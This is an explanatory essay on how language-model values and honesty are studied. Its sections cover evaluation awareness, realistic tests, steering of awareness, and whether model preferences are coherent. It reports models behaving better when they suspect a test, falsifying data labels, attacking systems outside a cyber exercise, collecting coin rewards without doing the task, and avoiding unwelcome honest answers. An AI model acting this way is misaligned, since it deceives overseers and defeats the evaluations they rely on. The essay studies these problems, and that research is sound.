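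If models can recognize tests, the one that behaves worse when it suspects nothing can still get the higher score. Suppose two models both behave well 99% of the time when they recognize a test. The newer one behaves well only 70% of the time otherwise, but it recognizes 90% of tests, so it scores 96.1%. The older one behaves well 80% of the time otherwise, but it recognizes only 30% of tests, so it scores 85.7%.

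Researchers can discard the trials in which the model mentions a test, which works if the model always mentions its suspicions. If it suspects a test in 90% of trials but mentions this in only half of those, it will still behave well in 95.5% of the remaining trials, because it suspected a test in most of those too.

### How often models recognize tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure whether models could tell evaluation transcripts from real use, and it found that they often could. That autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening," as Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'*.

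In 2026, Apollo Research put GPT-6 Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. At high reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

In one of these environments, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given Astra's awareness of being tested and a test period of only three days. Astra's stated awareness can't explain the whole difference between the models. Even if Astra had suspected a test in half of its runs and behaved perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other half would be only about 0.34%. Apollo's doubt is therefore strongest if Astra often recognized tests without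 saying so. That is plausible, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that models' internal signs of recognition only partly matched their statements.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released in November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests, as Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argues that equal scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. The formula shows when he would be right. Suppose two models both score 90% and behave well 99% of the time when they suspect a test. If the first suspects a test in 40% of trials, it behaves well 84% of the time when it does not suspect one. If the second suspects a test in 60% of trials, it behaves well only 76.5% of the time when it does not. This assumes that suspicion improves behavior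 and that both models behave equally well when suspicious. Mowshowitz also thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course, but one increase is weak evidence for that.

Anthropic uses a different measure. An investigator examines a model's internal states with interpretability tools, and an AI judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with Apollo's, which are based on what a model writes.

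The figures come from an essay by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticizes Anthropic's system card for giving little information about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In the invented example, this would be like reporting r without the gap between 0.99 and 0.80. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

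### More realistic tests and studies of real use

One response is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had a new model write a replacement. Another model simulated the tools' responses. When a judge model was asked to pick the real version from each pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

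Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations, far less often than in Apollo's environments. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain why Astra received fewer flags, though awareness that Astra didn't state still could.

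Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. But the institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted, so a model that would never knowingly attack a real company could still do so by mistake.

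Developers can also study real use, as the researchers with the wallets did. The model has no test to recognize, and a popular chatbot produces far more conversations than any field experiment. But the researcher can't choose the situation, and people rarely offer a chatbot a large, undetectable reward for lying. Users who create such situations may differ from other users in ways that also affect the model's behavior. Real misbehavior may also have hurt someone by the time a researcher finds it.

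### Changing a model's recognition from inside

A researcher can try to measure the effect of awareness by telling the model outright that it is in a test and seeing whether it behaves better, but the result can be ambiguous. In the invented example, a model that already recognizes 90% of tests would improve only from 97.1% to 99%. A model whose behavior doesn't depend on being tested would also change very little. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to make recognition less common.

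Some researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether the model recognizes a test, then remove or strengthen that direction. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B and measured the effect on a score meant to capture the model's bias toward preserving itself. Suppressing the direction left the score nearly unchanged. Strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of responses with words that signal awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%.

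On its face, this suggests that suspicion of a test had not lowered the original score much, and that the model would have looked less self-preserving if it had suspected a test more often. But the score fell by 16.8 percentage points, while the share of responses containing the telltale words rose by only 4.4 points. The keyword count can't show whether the model silently recognized the test in many other responses or whether the direction also affected something else, such as general caution.

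*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives some reason to take this objection seriously. Steering made the small model Llama-3.1-8B worse at telling tests from real use, and steering in random directions did not have the same effects. But steering also modestly lowered the model's accuracy on general tasks. A researcher who suppresses a model's recognition of tests and then sees more lying has to check that the model still understands the situation and has not just become less accurate.

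### When recognition cancels the benefit of repetition

Resetting a model between trials lets researchers change one detail of a scenario at a time to find out which details reveal that it is a test. This is harder with people, because someone who has sat through three odd scenarios will probably suspect the fourth.

The disadvantage is that copies of a model become suspicious of the same details. If a clumsy detail alerts one person in ten, the data from the other nine are still useful. The same detail may alert a model in nearly every run, and further runs would add few in which it went unnoticed.

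Recognizing a test can also distort a comparison between two versions of a conversation. Suppose that mentioning the teammate's departure has no direct effect on honesty but makes the story look more like a test, so suspicion rises from 20% to 80% of runs. With the probabilities used earlier, honest answers would rise from 83.8% to 95.2%. A researcher could replay both versions thousands of times, measure this difference precisely, and wrongly conclude that the model is more honest about absent colleagues.

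Test awareness matters less when the behavior has little to do with being watched. Gemma's mistake about the code disappeared when researchers renamed two inputs, and it is hard to see how suspicion of a test would explain that. It matters most for tests like the die-rolling experiments, which were designed to show whether someone stays honest when nobody can find out. If a model recognizes nearly every version of such a test, and nobody knows how it behaves when it doesn't, repeating it shows only how honest the model is when it thinks someone is checking.

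## Whether access or clear concepts limit the study of values

Even if researchers could stop a model from ever recognizing a test, they might still get conflicting evidence about its values. The model might say that honesty matters to it and answer honestly when asked, yet avoid conversations where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Whether that model values honesty depends partly on what "values honesty" means, and more data can't settle the definition. Some researchers think better access to models is the main route to progress. Others think the field mostly lacks clear concepts and good theories, and some expect access and concepts to improve each other.

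### Who holds which view

Olah is the best-known advocate of access. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, he urged his colleagues to exploit their advantages over neuroscientists "as ruthlessly as possible." Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that the same advantages make AI much easier to control than people.

Olah made his case to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in 2026. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), which an attendee wrote from notes, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand models, they probably can't understand brains either. But he also asked the audience for help. His 2021 essay describes a difficulty that access doesn't remove. Someone studying an artificial neuron often doesn't know what functions it might have, and so can't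 list the hypotheses to test.

In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording (2011) predicted that new techniques might shift the bottleneck in neuroscience from obtaining data to interpreting it. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that AI researchers who borrow neuroscientists' tools also inherit their problems. For example, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. A network with 50 parts has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of parts to silence, and a computer that tested a million sets a second would need about 36 years. Real networks may be more orderly than this. Summerfield and colleagues, who compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies, also blamed weak theory more than missing data.

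Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a way for access and theory to help each other. Neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools find what they are meant to find, so she suggested trying them first on artificial networks, which researchers can inspect completely. If a tool fails there, researchers have a reason to change it or to rethink what they are looking for.

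### The exchange between Belrose and Byrnes

Pope and Belrose argued that AI is easy to control partly because developers can reset its memory between experiments. Steven Byrnes (2023), who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

Byrnes accepted that researchers can see and change every weight in a language model, but doubted that this amounts to understanding it. He thought it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model reliably writes "apple" after some prompt instead of "banana," while engineers could probably explain an airplane's odd behavior much sooner. Another reader expected research on the insides of models to answer such questions within a decade. Byrnes thought that neither the access nor the lack of explanations alone justified optimism or pessimism.

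He also doubted that resets would keep working. Unlike today's language models, a future AI might keep learning as it acts, as people do. Reading the morning newspaper would make it a slightly different system, so the results of earlier experiments might no longer hold.

Belrose answered that researchers could include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn in different environments and observing the result. She denied that her argument depended on AI resembling a language model. Even if developers could only use prompts, she wrote, they would be better off than they are with humans "because we can run many controlled experiments."

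The evidence since then supports her claim about prompts. Karvonen and colleagues traced many surprising behaviors to their causes just by editing prompts and collecting new responses, which nobody could do with a person. But such experiments are less informative when a model recognizes the test, or when two motives would lead to the same answer in every situation anyone has thought to try.

Her answer about continual learning works for short periods. A developer could save a copy of the AI, let the original learn for a week and compare the two. But Byrnes said in a later comment that he was less worried about one newspaper than about years of learning on the job. No developer can try out years of experience in every workplace, so somebody has to decide which experiences are likely to change an AI's values, and that takes a theory of how values change.

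They also disagreed about what a desire is. Byrnes thinks that brains keep expectations and desires separate, but that a language model fresh from pretraining has no clear difference between expecting the next word and wanting it. Belrose denies that the separation is clean even in brains. Their disagreement affects how to interpret the story about the manager who praises the wrong person. A pretrained model that continues the story with an honest reply may only be predicting what such a character would say. Running the story more times would not show whether such a prediction can also be a preference.

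In a later exchange with another reader, Byrnes asked how a developer could reward an AI for reporting its intentions honestly. The developer would first need a way to identify the intentions in order to compare the report with them.

### A chip that neuroscientists' methods did not explain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. They applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and several other early computers. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Engineers designed the chip, so the correct explanation of how it works was already in textbooks. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers.

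They used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors," then removed each transistor in turn. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude instead that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

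Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections but missed an obvious one between two kinds of register. A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors did better, finding patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory. But the researchers could identify these patterns only because they already had a list of 25 important signals to compare them with.

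This is strong evidence that complete data is not enough for understanding. It is weaker evidence against experiments in general, because Jonas and Kording used a narrow set of behaviors. They thought removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They also thought the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test, so with full access, the difficult part was knowing what to test.

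A study of honesty could go wrong in the same way. If removing a component makes a model dishonest only in stories about offices, the component may still have a general function that those stories happen to need, like the Donkey Kong transistors. An activation that rises with honest answers may have little to do with honesty, just as the transistors whose activity tracked brightness had little to do with brightness.

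### What was missing from the map of a worm

Skeptics about access often cite *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long. The usual laboratory form has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections. Jain and Lichtman (2026) call such a map, known as a connectome, the "foundational blueprint of brain function." Forty years later, nobody can predict the worm's behavior in general from its connectome.

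The worm is a poorer example than the chip because its map doesn't show how strong the connections between neurons are or whether they excite or inhibit. Neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated individual neurons in living worms and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from what the map suggested, and they predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the map did. Better access helped in this case. When researchers have a language model's weights, missing wiring data can't explain a failure to understand it.

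### How experiments split "reward" in two

Sometimes an experiment shows that a concept is wrong. In the 1980s, many neuroscientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards, partly because animals with little dopamine stop working for food. The psychologist Kent Berridge had a separate way to measure pleasure, because rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

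Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. They seemed to have lost the motivation to get food, which Berridge called "wanting," but kept the pleasure of tasting it, which he called "liking."

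In later experiments, mice bred to have extra dopamine were more eager to reach a sweet reward but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Opioid drugs injected into a tiny area of the brain did increase those signs. The word "reward" had covered two processes, wanting something and enjoying it, that usually occur together.

This discovery needed both access and a good measure. Berridge would have had little reason to split the concept if he had been unable to remove the dopamine. And if he had measured only how much the rats ate, the result would have fitted the old theory. The measure is still open to question. Rats without most of their upper brain make the same faces, so "liking" in this sense may not require conscious pleasure.

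### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Research on AI preferences has plenty of data, yet its conclusions conflict. Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that these preferences are coherent in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a utility function. Such a function assigns each outcome a number, and the model tends to pick the outcome with the higher number. The fit was better in more capable models. They concluded that value systems emerge in models without anyone programming them, and that steering a model may take more than adjusting its outward behavior.

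*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps to explain what such a fit means. When a model has to answer with a single word fragment, it chooses by the same rule as a standard economic model of choice, the conditional logit:

P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Here u(A) is the model's raw score for answer A. Some pair of scores will fit any probability, so one choice says nothing about coherence. The formula can fail only when the same scores have to explain several choices. It then requires that:

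Odds of A over C = odds of A over B × odds of B over C

Suppose a model picks A over B by 3 to 1, and B over C by 2 to 1. It should then pick A over C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

The same paper found that being coherent about economic content is clearly distinct from being unaffected by features with no economic meaning. In an invented example, a model reliably prefers larger sums of money but also leans toward whichever option comes first. It picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when B does. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A, although order affected the choices far more than content did.

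In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found this kind of instability in surveys of models' cultural values. Answers changed considerably with the format of the question, and a model's resemblance to a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its resemblance on others. This doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, because answers can form a consistent ranking within one format, or on average across several, and still change when the format does.

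High consistency is easy to reproduce. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven recent models in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. But the paper also describes a "Utility-Behavior Gap," in which a model can reliably choose an outcome in a questionnaire without the prospect of that outcome affecting its behavior elsewhere.

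These figures may be compatible with the result from Ajayi and colleagues, in which only 41.3% of GPT-5.4's seven-grade sequences rose without a dip. Each sequence has six steps, so if dips occur independently with a 14% chance at each step, only 0.86⁶ ≈ 40% of sequences would have none. A model could therefore follow a ranking in most comparisons and still fail most sequences. The prompt also allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so a nearly indifferent model still had to choose, and its choices could easily produce a dip.

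### Choices with consequences for the model

In most of these studies, the model chose between descriptions, and its choice had no consequences. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting items in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also favored tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely, which the researchers called "leisure." They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even when those answers would help the person asking.

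Most honesty tests would not reveal that last tendency, because the researcher decides which questions the model has to answer. A model could correct the manager every time and still avoid such conversations whenever it could. A psychologist would probably describe a person like that as honest but conflict-averse, which takes two concepts instead of one.

The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as *Utility Engineering* had reported. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not explain many of these preferences. But part of the difference between more and less capable models may come from how well they understand the tasks. A weak model that can't tell which of two tasks is longer will choose inconsistently even if it dislikes long tasks as much as a strong model does.

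### When statements and choices disagree

Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared three Claude models' stated preferences with their choices in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They first asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. Then they put it in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. A model with no preference would take about 25% of its letters from each room.

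When the models could explore freely, Claude Opus 4 took 42% of its letters from the room that matched its stated interests, Sonnet 4 took 55%, and Sonnet 3.7 took 26%. Sonnet 3.7's stated interests therefore barely predicted its choices.

The researchers then made the favorite room ten times as expensive to enter as the room of criticism. Opus 4's share fell to 36% and Sonnet 4's to 28%. In another version, entering a room earned coins, and the room of criticism paid ten times as much as the favorite. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its favorite room. Sonnet 4 read nearly twice as many in the room of criticism, and Sonnet 3.7 more than twice as many. In some sessions, models went in and out of the best-paying room to collect coins without reading anything.

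Tagliabue and Dung argued that demand for the favorite room should have fallen close to zero at ten times the price, so a share of about 25% still suggests a strong preference. This is doubtful, because coins bought only entry to rooms, so the models had no reason to save them. The researchers also acknowledged that they never explained what the coins were for.

They also gave the models a 42-item questionnaire on well-being, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 177.7 normally and 204.0 when asked to put its answers in a code block, although scores in either format usually varied by only about 5 points between runs. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210.0 to 253.1 when each question followed an unrelated dialogue between two people who felt insecure. Within each format, the answers were still consistent with one another, even though a fresh copy of the model answered each question. Tagliabue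 and Dung compared this pattern to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another when someone nudges the dial.

The choice of models also matters. Most of the others the researchers tried refused to answer as much as 80% to 100% of the time, apparently because their developers had trained them not to say they have feelings.

Internal evidence can also conflict with a model's choices. For example, the direction in Qwen predicted its preferences but didn't control them. Resistance to change is a separate property, since the models that Liu and colleagues trained could share a political preference but differ in how hard it was to change.

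Averaging all these measures into one score could hide real differences between them. If Berridge had averaged how much his rats ate with how often they licked their lips, he would have missed that wanting food and liking it are separate. If two measures of a model's values still disagree after researchers have dealt with noise and bad wording, they may be measuring two different things that need separate names.

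### Five criteria for saying that a model has a value

A claim that a model values honesty is easier to check if it comes with tests that the model could fail. Each of the tests below also depends on an assumption about what a value is:

| Criterion | How to test it | What it assumes a value is |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under rewording | Replay the choice in many wordings, with harmless paraphrases as a baseline | A response to meaning |
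| Generalization | Use new kinds of situation, including tasks where the model acts | A tendency that reaches across situations |
| Causal role | Patch, remove or steer the internal state | Something inside the model that produces choices |
| Persistence when costly | Raise the price of honesty, or train a copy to lie | Something with a strength that other motives can outweigh |
| Separation from ability and role-play | Check what the model understands, then change its character | A property of the model itself |

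Most of these tests need only prompts, as Belrose's argument implies, but testing for a causal role or retraining a copy requires more access.

Requiring answers to stay the same under any rewording would rule out human values too. In a 1940 survey, 62% of Americans asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes. A fairer criterion is that changing a relevant detail, such as whether a lie would hurt someone, should affect a model's answer more than a paraphrase does, and in the direction the value predicts. The well-being questionnaire does badly even by this standard, because a request for a code block moved Opus 4's score by about five times its usual variation.

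Predicting a model's other choices about countries is an easy test of whether a ranking generalizes, because the ranking was fitted to choices of the same kind. For a harder test, a researcher could measure how the model weighs honesty against money in stories about offices, then use the result to predict its choices in sport, in politics, and when it fills in an expense form. The researcher has to make these predictions before seeing the choices, because otherwise they could explain any result by adding another motive. Chomsky made this complaint about Skinner.

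Something can predict a result without causing it. The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug that can cause headaches. Headaches might predict which patients' symptoms improve, but curing the headaches would not bring the symptoms back. Similarly, an activation might predict honest choices only because it tracks how formal the conversation is. Patching or steering the activation can test this, though both methods sometimes lead to the wrong cause.

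The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it has them predicts its behavior well. On his view, a model could value honesty even if no particular activation represented honesty. The causal test would still be useful, because a prediction based on a cause is more likely to hold in untested situations.

**Persistence despite a penalty.** The penalty has to be something the model tends to avoid, so the coins were a poor choice. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that tedious work would be better, since their models avoided it. A researcher could require a model to sort a long list by hand if it admits a mistake, but not if it hides the mistake. Making the list longer until the model stops admitting the mistake would give a rough measure of how strong its tendency toward honesty is. Retraining, by contrast, measures how many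 examples of lying it takes to change that tendency. A model might keep admitting mistakes despite a long list but start lying after a little training, so the two results should stay separate.

**Separation from ability and role-play.** Checking ability is fairly simple, because the researcher can ask the model who did the analysis. Role-play is harder, because the right test depends on whether values belong to the model or to the character it plays. Suppose a model is honest as a helpful assistant but lies when a prompt tells it to play a swindler. If values belong to the model, the lying counts against its honesty. If they belong to the character, the lying is expected, and the useful question is how easily the assistant takes on a different character during ordinary use.

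Gilg and colleagues could control which task the model Gemma chose by steering it along one direction, but the same direction favored harmful responses when Gemma played an evil character. Two researchers could accept both results and still disagree about whether Gemma has values of its own, because one is asking about the model and the other about the character it is playing.
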